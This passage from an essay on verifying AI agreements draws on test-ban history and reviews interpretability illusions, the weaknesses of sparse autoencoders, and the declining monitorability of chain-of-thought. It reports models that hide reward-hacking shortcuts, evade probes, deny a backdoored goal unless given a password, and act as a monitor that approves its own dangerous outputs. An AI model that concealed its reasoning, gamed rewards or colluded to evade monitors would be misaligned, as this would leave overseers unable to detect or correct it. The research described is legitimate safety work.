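Neither side could say what makes an explanation the true one. Makelov and colleagues admitted that this is hard to define. They also admitted that the MLP layer might really contain two position signals that cancel each other out, but thought this unlikely because the same coincidence would have to occur in every such layer.

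### When several explanations fit perfectly

Later work made this problem look more general. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's standards identify a single explanation of what a network does. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

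Researchers usually try to explain a network's behavior in one of two ways. Some find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behavior by itself, and then work out what its pieces do. Others start with a possible algorithm and look for a part of the network that matches it. For example, they might suspect that the network computes XOR as "at least one input is on, but not both." To test this, they patch the network's activations and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

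Méloux and colleagues found that neither approach gave a unique answer. Many circuits reproduced the XOR network's behavior without error, and a given circuit had several valid interpretations. They tested only two candidate algorithms for XOR. Both matched the network perfectly under every intervention, and each matched it in more than one place.

A perfect score on these tests therefore does not show that the explanation is the only one. It is hard to know how far this applies to large models, where nobody can list all the candidate explanations. A large model has many more parts from which to build rival explanations, but researchers can also test it on much richer inputs, which might rule out many of those explanations.

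*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives two reasons why several explanations might fit. The evidence may be too weak to distinguish them, in which case stricter requirements on what counts as an explanation can help. Or the network may contain several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behavior. Researchers have disabled components of language models and seen other parts take over. More targeted interventions can help to separate such mechanisms, but an auditor who disables one of them and sees no change in behavior might wrongly conclude that it was unimportant.

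One way to avoid the problem is to compare models without explaining them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share a mechanism, and demonstrates it on toy networks and pretrained language models. If the method became reliable enough, auditors might use it to check whether an updated model still works like one they had already examined, though they would still need some other reason to trust the original.

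### Finding meaning in random networks

A simple way to catch a misleading method is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. In a similar case in 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had made so many comparisons, without correcting for the number, that some were bound to look significant by chance.

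*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the weak correlations. Results that remain well above chance after this correction, but are no better than those from a random network, are harder to deal with.

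This matters for the deception probes that auditors might use. A random network still carries information about which words are in a text, and a probe may guess the answer from those words. Auditors can correct for this by running the same probe on a randomized copy of the model and counting only the improvement over that copy. When the researchers tried this, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller. They call this check "a low bar" because beating a random network does not show that an explanation is unique or that the model uses what the probe reads.

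Sparse autoencoders have had more trouble with such checks. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction that ideally represents one understandable concept, and nearly all the z's are zero for any given input. If the method works, it turns an unreadable list of numbers into a short list of concepts. Researchers often judge the result by how accurately the sum reproduces the activations and by how well another AI model can describe when each feature is active.

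In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open research models, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The automated interpretability scores were similar in many settings. A high score alone is therefore not enough to show that the features reflect anything the model has learned to compute.

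A year later Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the tools on artificial data whose features they knew. They created 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each of four leading designs a dictionary of exactly the right size. When all features were equally common, three designs accounted for about 67 percent of the variation in the data, which would normally seem fairly good. Yet one of those three had found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9 percent of them.

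They then made some features much more common than others, as in real models. All four designs now accounted for 71 percent of the variation, but TopK found only 43 percent of the features and the other three found 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. This is a serious weakness for an audit, where the target would often be rare.

The same researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on two open language models, with about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, after setting parts of the autoencoders at random. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move at most about 37 degrees from those values. In a third, the researchers chose at random which inputs would trigger each feature, and the autoencoder could learn only the trigger thresholds and feature directions.

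| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of describing the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given concept in single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most troubling because it concerns interventions, not just readable descriptions. Nobody could certify a sparse autoencoder for use in an audit based on scores that a partly random one can match. A fully trained autoencoder may still have found meaningful features that the tests are too crude to detect.

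### How the tools stand at the end of 2026

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, think the field has been wrong to look beyond individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons in older networks were hard to understand mostly because of ordinary design flaws and weak tools. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, without first training an autoencoder to untangle them. In support of a similar view, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable, and compare them with random directions.

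If they are right, auditors would have a natural set of units to work with and less reason to search through arbitrary mixtures like (1, 1, 0)/√2, which would remove one source of illusions. Explanations still would not be unique, because the rival circuits that Méloux and colleagues found were made of individual neurons.

The large laboratories have meanwhile become less interested in complete explanations. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, one of the three people who described the illusion in 2023, co-wrote it.

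Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of a model's mechanisms but now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers increasingly need to examine activations directly. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why its models have misbehaved. Lindsey describes a growing urgency to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques for monitoring activations, so the team evidently does not regard them as finished.

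*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. The tool starts as two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool indicated that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so.

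Korznikov and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious here, since sparse autoencoders also learn by reconstruction and can reconstruct well while missing most of the true features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what the descriptions suggested with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts, which makes their findings about Claude more credible. A description without such corroboration is better treated as a lead than as a finding.

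### What an auditor would have to stop claiming

The five questions about evasion also apply to illusions, although there is no evader. Illusions are possible in principle, and researchers have demonstrated them in a real language model and in random networks. It is less clear that they matter at the scale of a serious audit. The patch in GPT-2's MLP layer flipped few answers, and the tests of sparse autoencoders used models far smaller than the ones states would most want to examine.

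An auditor needs to know how often a method misleads, just as an evader needs to know whether a trick will work, but none of these studies gives an error rate for audits of large models. Auditors can still find signs of an illusion by patching the whole component, repeating the analysis on a randomized copy of the model, or checking whether the explanation predicts the model's behavior on new inputs. Illusions therefore rule out some of the claims that would make interpretability audits most attractive, but they don't make such audits useless.

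An auditor could still say that patching a certain direction changes the model's answers, but could not conclude from this that the model stores the variable there. If a probe does much better on the real model than on a randomized copy, that is evidence that the model has learned something related to deception, but not that its answers depend on what the probe reads. The auditor would have to describe a circuit as one explanation that fits the tests rather than as the mechanism.

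Some proposals for audits need the stronger claims. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), a position paper from the company Lexsi Labs, suggests that traceable circuits could let a regulator confirm that a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms. It acknowledges that several explanations may fit the same behavior, and warns of "explanation theater," in which a persuasive story fails under scrutiny. Suppose a regulator finds a circuit that ignores an applicant's sex and reproduces every decision in the test. Another circuit that uses the applicant's sex might reproduce them too. In an audit between rival states, each side would have reason to present the circuit that suited it, and a method that accepts any circuit with a perfect score could not decide between them.

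## When a model's internal signals stop revealing what it does

An interpretability illusion can mislead auditors even if the model they are studying never changes. Models also change, so two states might agree on a probe that works well, then find a year later that it misses much of what it used to detect.

A model's internal signals could stop revealing what it does in three ways. A state or developer might deliberately train the model to conceal something. Training might teach the model to show less without anyone intending it. Or a more capable model might need less of the visible reasoning that monitors rely on. An inspector from a rival state might see only that the signal had faded, not why.

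In the 1959 dispute, the possible evader was always a state, and the rock it tested in behaved the same way from year to year. Once seismologists knew how strongly explosions shook the ground at a test site, they could keep using the same formula there. A new AI model is more like a new test site, and developers release several a year. A model can also change in response to a monitor if the monitor's verdicts influence its training.

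Most of the recent evidence concerns written reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers often use a second model to check this text for signs of misbehavior. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) called this kind of monitoring a promising but possibly fragile way to oversee AI. Because a chain of thought is the model's own text, it is less direct evidence than activations, but it also gives monitors some view of how the model reached its answer.

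### Hiding something on purpose

In 2025 researchers found that developers can train models so that probes miss what they were built to detect, including probes not used in the training. This is the closest AI counterpart to decoupling, because a state that wants to cheat would have reason to think it might succeed.

The state would also have an advantage over a bomb tester, who cannot safely carry out a full trial. A developer can examine its own models on its own computers without outsiders noticing.

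### Training that teaches a model to show less

Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers may then penalize shortcuts. If they also penalize mentions of shortcuts in the chain of thought, the model can avoid that penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

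Google discovered that it had accidentally applied such a penalty to written reasoning. To estimate the effect, it analyzed a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

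Suppose the number of shortcuts really did rise by 26 percent. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, there would have been 126 at the end. The model would have taken about 46 of them silently, up from about 11, and mentioned 80, down only slightly from 89. An auditor who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by about a quarter.

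Google also had a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But this was only one small experiment on written reasoning, and a probe reading the model's activations might have done better. Even after the decline, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. A monitor could still have caught many of them, but its count would have been a poor guide to the total.

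A developer could avoid this mistake and still lose some of the signal. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other ways this can happen. A model may do some of its reasoning in a form other than text. Because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, training that rewards only the answer can also change the reasoning. The paper's experiments add another cause, which is rewards that don't match what the developer wants.

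Some of this damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. The reward does not use a monitor's verdicts, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy a particular monitor. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, including one trained against a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. In models without such damage, the extra training helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses.

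This is encouraging for a developer that wants its models to be readable. But a rival state would have to persuade the developer to use the extra training, and then check that the resulting model was as readable as it looked.

### Models that need to write less down

Written reasoning can become less useful even if nobody makes a mistake. A person who is good at arithmetic can do in their head what others have to work out on paper, and models seem to be developing in a similar way.

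OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. Some changes to the network's design also improved this ability.

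The researchers also studied how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains, and found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. They call both this measure and the measure of silent problem-solving imperfect proxies, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can omit something may not tend to do so. But they expect models' written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

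draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with pretraining, and asks all the leading laboratories to publish how the two are related in their own models. States could use such figures to anticipate when an agreed method based on written reasoning would need replacing. The figures would not reveal whether a particular model was hiding anything.

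The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before their release, has seen a similar trend. In May 2026 it published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a forecast drawing on 25 expert interviews. By December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated."

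*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had solved problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not estimate how often models do this in ordinary use.

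OpenAI's research shows how quickly a reassuring result can become outdated. In December 2025, its *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most leading models were "fairly monitorable" and that reinforcement learning did not appear to harm monitorability much at the scale then in use. In March 2026, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their written reasoning, and that additional training after pretraining reduced this control. OpenAI judged that such control was unlikely to be a major risk yet. Eight months later, the company reported that reinforcement learning could increase that control.

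The Geneva experts' figures also lasted only a few months, but they had been wrong from the start. OpenAI's March findings may well have been right about the models that existed then. If two states had based an agreed method on those findings, they could have worked carefully and still needed to reconsider the method by the end of the year.

Developers depend on this evidence too. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra, points out that OpenAI's case for the model's good behavior relies heavily on monitoring its chain of thought. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race toward models that nobody can monitor. In 2025, he and other researchers asked developers to measure and report monitorability. The European Union's code of practice now requires such a report to its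 AI Office, which sets at least one precedent for telling an outside authority when the signal weakens.

### Was it cheating?

Under a treaty, the right response to a fading signal would depend on its cause. Deliberate concealment would be a serious violation. If training had accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning, the model would need retraining, and if the signal had faded through ordinary progress, auditors would need a different method. A state that treated all three as cheating would make many false accusations, but always accepting an innocent explanation would give cheats an easy excuse.

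*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitoring into a chain of five conditions, one of which is that the monitor catches harm, and proposes an indicator that developers could disclose for each. If several indicators deteriorate together, the earliest broken link in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. This could establish that monitoring had become weaker even when nobody could identify the exact cause, but it would not establish whether anyone had intended it.

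Google could identify the cause because it had the training records and a second run for comparison. Foreign inspectors would need similar records, which would also reveal much about how the developer trains its models. A state might refuse to hand them over to hide cheating or, if it was honest, to protect its companies' secrets. The Soviet Union's resistance to inspections had the same two possible explanations.

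Outsiders usually see less of a model's reasoning than developers do. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed products in May 2026, reports that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the original text, and that several of Anthropic's most advanced models left the reasoning out by default. These are commercial policies, and a treaty could give inspectors more access. But if an agreement relied on what any customer can see, a rival state would have very little to check.

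### The case for looking inside

As models write down less of their reasoning, auditors have the same reason as Anthropic to turn to activations.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) makes a general case for white-box tools, which read a model's internal workings, while black-box monitors see only its inputs and outputs. The team accepts that a model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But they argue that more strategic deception, such as lying only when it will not be caught, probably requires the model to keep track of both the truth and its own concealment. If so, its activations should contain something a probe can detect.

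To show how a model's outputs can mislead, the FAR.AI team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a question about physics. When a black-box monitor questioned it, the model convincingly denied having this goal unless it received a password. The team also built a monitor model that judged the safety of nearly all transcripts accurately but always approved its own dangerous answers, even though nothing in the transcripts identified their source. A simple probe cannot collude in this way because it is a weighted sum and has no goals.

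Probes have weaknesses too. A linear probe can detect only what the model represents in a suitably simple form, and it may pick up the wrong property. It may also work badly in situations unlike its training examples. A black-box monitor could do better there, since it is usually a language model with broad knowledge of the world. The team considers this problem underexplored and calls for much larger and more varied experiments.

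The team is more optimistic that models will not learn to hide from probes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers reward and penalize outputs, which puts less pressure on the activations. The model also needs its existing internal representations to do its work, so suppressing them tends to make it less capable. The team therefore expects hiding from a probe to be harder than hiding from a black-box monitor, and reports finding surprisingly little hiding from probes in its own experiments.

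This is a good reason to expect probes to keep working despite many of the changes that training causes by accident. It is much less reassuring about a hostile state, which could go beyond ordinary training and might accept a somewhat less capable model in order to hide what the model does. An audit could therefore work well for a company checking its own models and still fail for a government that relies on it to check a rival's.

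### Why a clean result proves little

In 2025 Neel Nanda explained why he no longer believed that interpretability might be the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI. That view is appealing because faking internal processes seems much harder than faking answers. But he argued that people who hold it apply a demanding standard to black-box methods and forget to apply it to interpretability.

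Nanda's main objections would remain even if no model could disguise its thoughts. The tools make errors, and researchers cannot tell how much of a model they have failed to understand. They may find evidence of deception, but to prove there is none, they would have to know they had not missed any. He therefore doubts that interpretability or black-box methods can be highly reliable against AI far more intelligent than people. By highly reliable, he means something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

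He would still keep interpretability as one layer among several, since its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. For models that are dangerous but not vastly superhuman, he thinks even an imperfect layer is well worth having. In 2025 he thought reading the chain of thought was an easier place to start, partly because models probably have to write down intermediate steps on tasks at the limit of their ability. They may still have to, but the results for GPT-6 Astra show that models can now do considerably harder work before they need to write steps down.

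Nanda's argument is awkward for a skeptical rival because compliance usually means that something is absent. If a state has promised not to deploy deceptive models, its rival wants to know that the deployed models are not deceptive, which is what interpretability is worst at showing. A clean audit should make the rival only somewhat more confident. A suspicious audit could be more useful if it gave inspectors something specific to investigate.

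Test-ban monitors, like AI auditors, could not prove that nothing was hidden, but they could estimate how large an explosion they might miss. Auditors have no comparable estimate for deception, so a rival government would find it hard to judge how much risk it was accepting.

### Evidence that would persuade a rival

Even a correct finding may be of little use if nobody believes it. Redwood Research, which works on ways to control untrustworthy AI, argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that a suspicious probe reading will not persuade people to take strong and expensive action. They will need to see the model do something they can recognize as bad. Redwood expects this even if the internal method has very good theoretical and experimental support.

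The argument concerns people in general, but it should apply more strongly to rival governments. Officials would have to accuse another state based on a number that few of them understood, and the accused state could blame a faulty probe. A harmful action is easier to discuss because, if inspectors find an input that makes the model sabotage a task, both states can run the model on it and look at the result.

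Behavior can also be misleading. Redwood warns that investigators who search hard enough may be able to make almost any model look misaligned, so the accused state could reasonably ask how many inputs the investigators tried. If the states accepted only behavioral evidence, they would be least likely to catch the models that are best at recognizing tests.

Redwood and FAR.AI disagree less than they seem to, because FAR.AI is mainly concerned with detecting deception and Redwood with convincing other people of it. Redwood accepts that internal methods can help investigators find bad behavior they would otherwise have missed. These methods can also help explain the behavior, for example by supporting the view that a model sabotaged research deliberately. An internal reading would be more persuasive if it accurately predicted what the model did next.

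Redwood also suggests that internal evidence could trigger commitments made in advance, perhaps even in a binding contract. In a treaty, states might agree that a probe reading above some level entitles the other side to ask questions or run more tests, so that nobody would first have to prove that the model was deceptive. States would be more likely to honor such a rule if the first step took little effort and did not amount to an accusation. However, only high readings would trigger the rule, so it would not help with a model whose signal had faded.

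## Thresholds, margins and overlapping evidence

An agreement that relies on a single detection method can fail if someone finds a good way to evade that method. States can reduce this risk before anyone has thought of the evasion, by requiring the method to detect less and by collecting evidence that does not depend on it. American and Soviet negotiators tried both in the early 1960s, and much of what they proposed has a counterpart in recent plans for checking on AI.

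### Banning the signal instead of the explosion

On 11 February 1960 the United States stopped trying to ban every underground test at once and, as Richards and Zavales recount, proposed to ban only those that produced a seismic signal above magnitude 4.75. When the control posts could not identify events above that level, inspectors would visit about 30 percent of them. The Americans expected about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. The powers would also do research together and lower the threshold as methods improved. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold but not the inspection quota, and it insisted on a moratorium on smaller tests.

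The figure of 4.75 came from a group of scientists working for George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser. Keeny, in *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny*, a White House paper from that January, reproduces their estimates for the Soviet Union:

| Threshold | Assumed yield (kt) | Earthquakes a year above it | Unidentified, full network | Unidentified, posts only in the US and USSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
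| 5.00 | 43 | 59 | 8 | 27 |
| 4.75 | 19 | 105 | 25 | 70 |
| 4.50 | 8 | 185 | 95 | 150 |
| 4.25 | 3.3 | 335 | 245 | 300 |
| 4.00 | 1.45 | 580 | 490 | 545 |

The last column probably explains the 20 visits, since 30 percent of 70 is 21. Lowering the threshold to 4.25 would have left four to ten times as many doubtful events and given a tester more reason to dig a cavity. Raising it to 5.00, as the Defense Department wanted, would have legalized tests of about 40 kt that the system could probably have policed.

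Another advantage of limiting the signal was that the two sides could agree on a magnitude without settling their dispute over how strongly the Nevada explosions had shaken the ground. Because of that dispute, the Americans took a magnitude of 4.75 to mean about 19 kt, while on the Soviet reading it meant about 2 kt.

The limit also made decoupling legal. At a meeting recorded by the U.S. State Department, Douglas Dillon, the acting Secretary of State, said that the United States could test a 30 kt weapon in a cavity and this "would not be cheating," because the treaty would limit only the signal. A rule that forbids only what instruments can detect cannot be evaded, but it may permit much of what the treaty was meant to stop.

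States could write similarly narrow rules for AI. Auditors may be able to establish that a model passes an agreed set of tests, or that the model in use is the one they tested, even though they can't establish that a model never deceives anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states can skip or simplify some checks if they only want to verify a narrow claim, such as how a developer used particular chips. Such rules would also have Dillon's loophole, because a model that passed every listed test and deceived people in some other way would be legal.

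### What 4.75 turned out to mean

The Americans relied on their early Nevada formula for magnitude. The formulas that seismologists later derived for the two main test sites give very different yields at 4.75:

| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American experts, 1960: 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | 19 kt |
| Nevada, as reported in 1981: 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | about 10 kt |
| Main Soviet site, as reported in 1992: 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kt |

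The same rule would therefore have let the United States test weapons about four times as powerful as the Soviet Union could. Neither government knew this when it accepted the number. If they had signed, the Soviet Union would eventually have had good reason to call the treaty unfair.

An early hint came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT in Kirghizia and reported that the signal was as strong as that of a 5 kt nuclear explosion under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter did not accept the comparison because the Soviets had given no confirming details, but Richards and Zavales think it was about right.

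The United States got a similar surprise from its own Gnome test in December 1961, a 3 kt explosion in New Mexico salt. The Cowboy results had led scientists to expect a signal about two and a half times weaker than from the same explosion in tuff, but the signal was significantly stronger than that of Logan, a 5 kt explosion in tuff. Seismologists also estimated Gnome's depth at about 130 km, when it was actually about 350 meters. The Soviet Union had proposed barring inspections of events deeper than 60 km, and under that rule Gnome would have passed as an earthquake.

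In 1962 the United States abandoned the threshold, partly because magnitude was hard to determine. It still had no agreement on inspections, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

The most popular proxy in AI is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use it as an example because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. They say the size of a training run is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk. A compute limit would also allow more capable models as training became more efficient, whereas the formula for a test site did not change once seismologists had found it. Baker and colleagues recommend that states reassess such thresholds periodically.

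A threshold on a probe's score would need calibration too, since a score of 0.8 may be alarming in one model and ordinary in another. Kistiakowsky's group favored 4.75 partly because the Blanca explosion had registered about that magnitude, which gave them one direct measurement at the proposed threshold. Auditors could similarly train copies of each model to misbehave in known ways and record the probe's scores on them.

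They would also need a margin. Measurements of the same explosion could differ by 0.1 to 0.2 magnitude units, so Kistiakowsky expected a careful tester to stay at about half the permitted yield. If an honest model's score varied as much from one audit to the next, its developer would have to keep the score well below the limit or risk a false accusation.

### How many inspections are enough?

Keeny objected to the Pentagon's demand that inspectors visit every unidentified event above the threshold. One secret test would gain a country little, he argued, and a government planning a whole series would have to get away with it every time. If inspectors visit a share p of doubtful events, chosen at random, the chance that they visit at least one of n violations is

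1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each violation has a 30 percent chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 51 percent for two violations and 83 percent for five. Keeny expected inspections to do better than random selection, because the Americans would choose which Soviet events to inspect and could use secret intelligence to pick the most suspicious. The Soviet government could not be sure how much the Americans knew.

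However, inspectors could visit the site of a violation and still miss the evidence. Press, one of the American seismologists at Geneva, warned in *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test Ban* (1960) that a violator would smooth over the surface, leaving inspectors to find radioactive material a thousand feet down in a hole perhaps a hundred feet wide. If inspectors succeeded half the time, the chance of exposing at least one of five violations would fall from 83 to 56 percent.

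The governments argued mostly about the number of visits. In 1961 the United States asked for 20 a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 they had reached eight to ten against two or three. The value of those offers depended on how many suspicious events there were, and that number was falling. According to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum for the File* (1963), William Foster, who led the American disarmament agency, now expected 40 or 50 a year, and thought intelligence might clear as many as half of them. If that left 25, the positions compare as follows:

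| Position | Visits a year | Suspicious events a year | Chance of visiting a given violation | Chance of visiting at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1961 | 20 | 70 | 29% | 81% |
| Soviet Union, 1961 | 3 | 70 | 4% | 20% |
| United States, early 1963 | 8–10 | 25 | 32–40% | 85–92% |
| Soviet Union, early 1963 | 2–3 | 25 | 8–12% | 34–47% |

These rough figures assume random selection and five violations in one year. The 1961 pool also includes only events above magnitude 4.75, while the 1963 proposals had no threshold. Even so, better seismology had probably made the Soviet offer about twice as useful without any concession from Moscow, though it was still a weak deterrent. Press was right to warn in 1960 that splitting the difference would not necessarily produce a safe number.

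The Americans came down to seven inspections in March 1963. Their delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the number was highly theoretical until the parties had agreed what an inspection was. He quoted Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who had said that the negotiators in Geneva had not yet answered the question "the number of what?"

Setting the number of inspections as a percentage of unidentified events would have avoided some of this trouble. As Keeny's paper explains, a percentage adjusts to years with many earthquakes. It also gives the host a reason to improve the detection system, because fewer unidentified events mean fewer foreign inspectors. A fixed number is simpler to explain and easier to negotiate, but it gives nobody a reason to improve the instruments.

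The same choice would arise with AI audits. If the number of intrusive follow-up audits depended on how many alarms remained unexplained, developers would have a reason to build models that are easier to interpret, but also models that set off fewer alarms, whether or not those models behaved better. Seismologists did not have this problem, because no government can alter its earthquakes to set off fewer alarms. A small fixed minimum of randomly chosen follow-up audits would keep some risk of discovery even for a developer whose models never set off an alarm.

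Doing Keeny's calculation for AI would first require error rates. Auditors could start to estimate them by training models to deceive in known ways, then write the share they catch and the rate of false alarms into the agreement. This would take many trials. An audit that catches all of 30 such models could still miss about one in ten, because an audit that misses one in ten has a 4 percent chance (0.9³⁰) of catching all 30. The result would also apply only to the kinds of deception the auditors had thought to train.

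### Listening from close by

A quota could not help with an explosion that nobody recorded. The only suggestion Press knew of that might provide some security against decoupled tests was Bethe's proposal to place unmanned stations between the manned posts. With instruments a few hundred kilometers apart, the network would detect decoupled explosions and might identify them as suspicious. Nearby stations receive a stronger signal, including the high frequencies that a cavity muffles least.

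Unlike a bigger quota or a lower threshold, Bethe's idea targets a weakness in the evasion method. Press thought the idea was sound but politically impossible, because the Soviet Union would not accept so many instruments on its territory.

Negotiators did discuss a much smaller version. In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting, one of a series of unofficial conferences on disarmament, suggested sealed automatic stations, soon known as "black boxes." The Soviet Union offered to accept three and wanted them to replace inspections. The United States thought it might manage with seven, but wanted inspections as well. Even seven stations would have been far too few in a country that size to do what Bethe had in mind.

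Other evidence could reveal some of the tests that seismology would miss. American scientists found that an explosion in loose alluvium gives a seismic signal only a seventh as strong as one in tuff, which makes alluvium an obvious place to cheat. But the ground above such an explosion would most likely sink, leaving a hollow that aircraft could photograph. Seismometers and aerial photographs would therefore rarely both miss a test in alluvium.

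### Counting chips and measuring power

Physical evidence about AI comes mainly from the specialized chips that developers use to train and run models. Inspectors can count chips, watch the buildings that house them and measure their electricity use without looking inside a model.

Baker and colleagues divide the job into four questions:

- Did the developer train and run its declared models in the way it described?
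- Do those models have the properties the rules require?
- Are known data centers doing any large-scale work that nobody declared?
- Are there hidden data centers?

They propose six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. A cheat needs to get past only one of the four questions and will pick the easiest, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest answer.

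Inspectors use power meters to estimate how much computing a site has done, then compare the estimate with the work the developer declared. They can also rerun samples of that work in a secure facility to check that the declarations are true. A margin of error that is acceptable at one data center could be too large at a bigger one. If the estimate is accurate to within 5 percent, the error could hide the work of 500 chips at a site with 10,000, and of 5,000 chips at a site with 100,000. Baker and colleagues count the use of thousands of chips over several months as large-scale.

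Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could reliably show what kind of work chips are doing if a government were trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful about limiting connections between chips. Inspectors might allow groups of, say, 128 chips to exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The slow links could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips must exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the developer's code.

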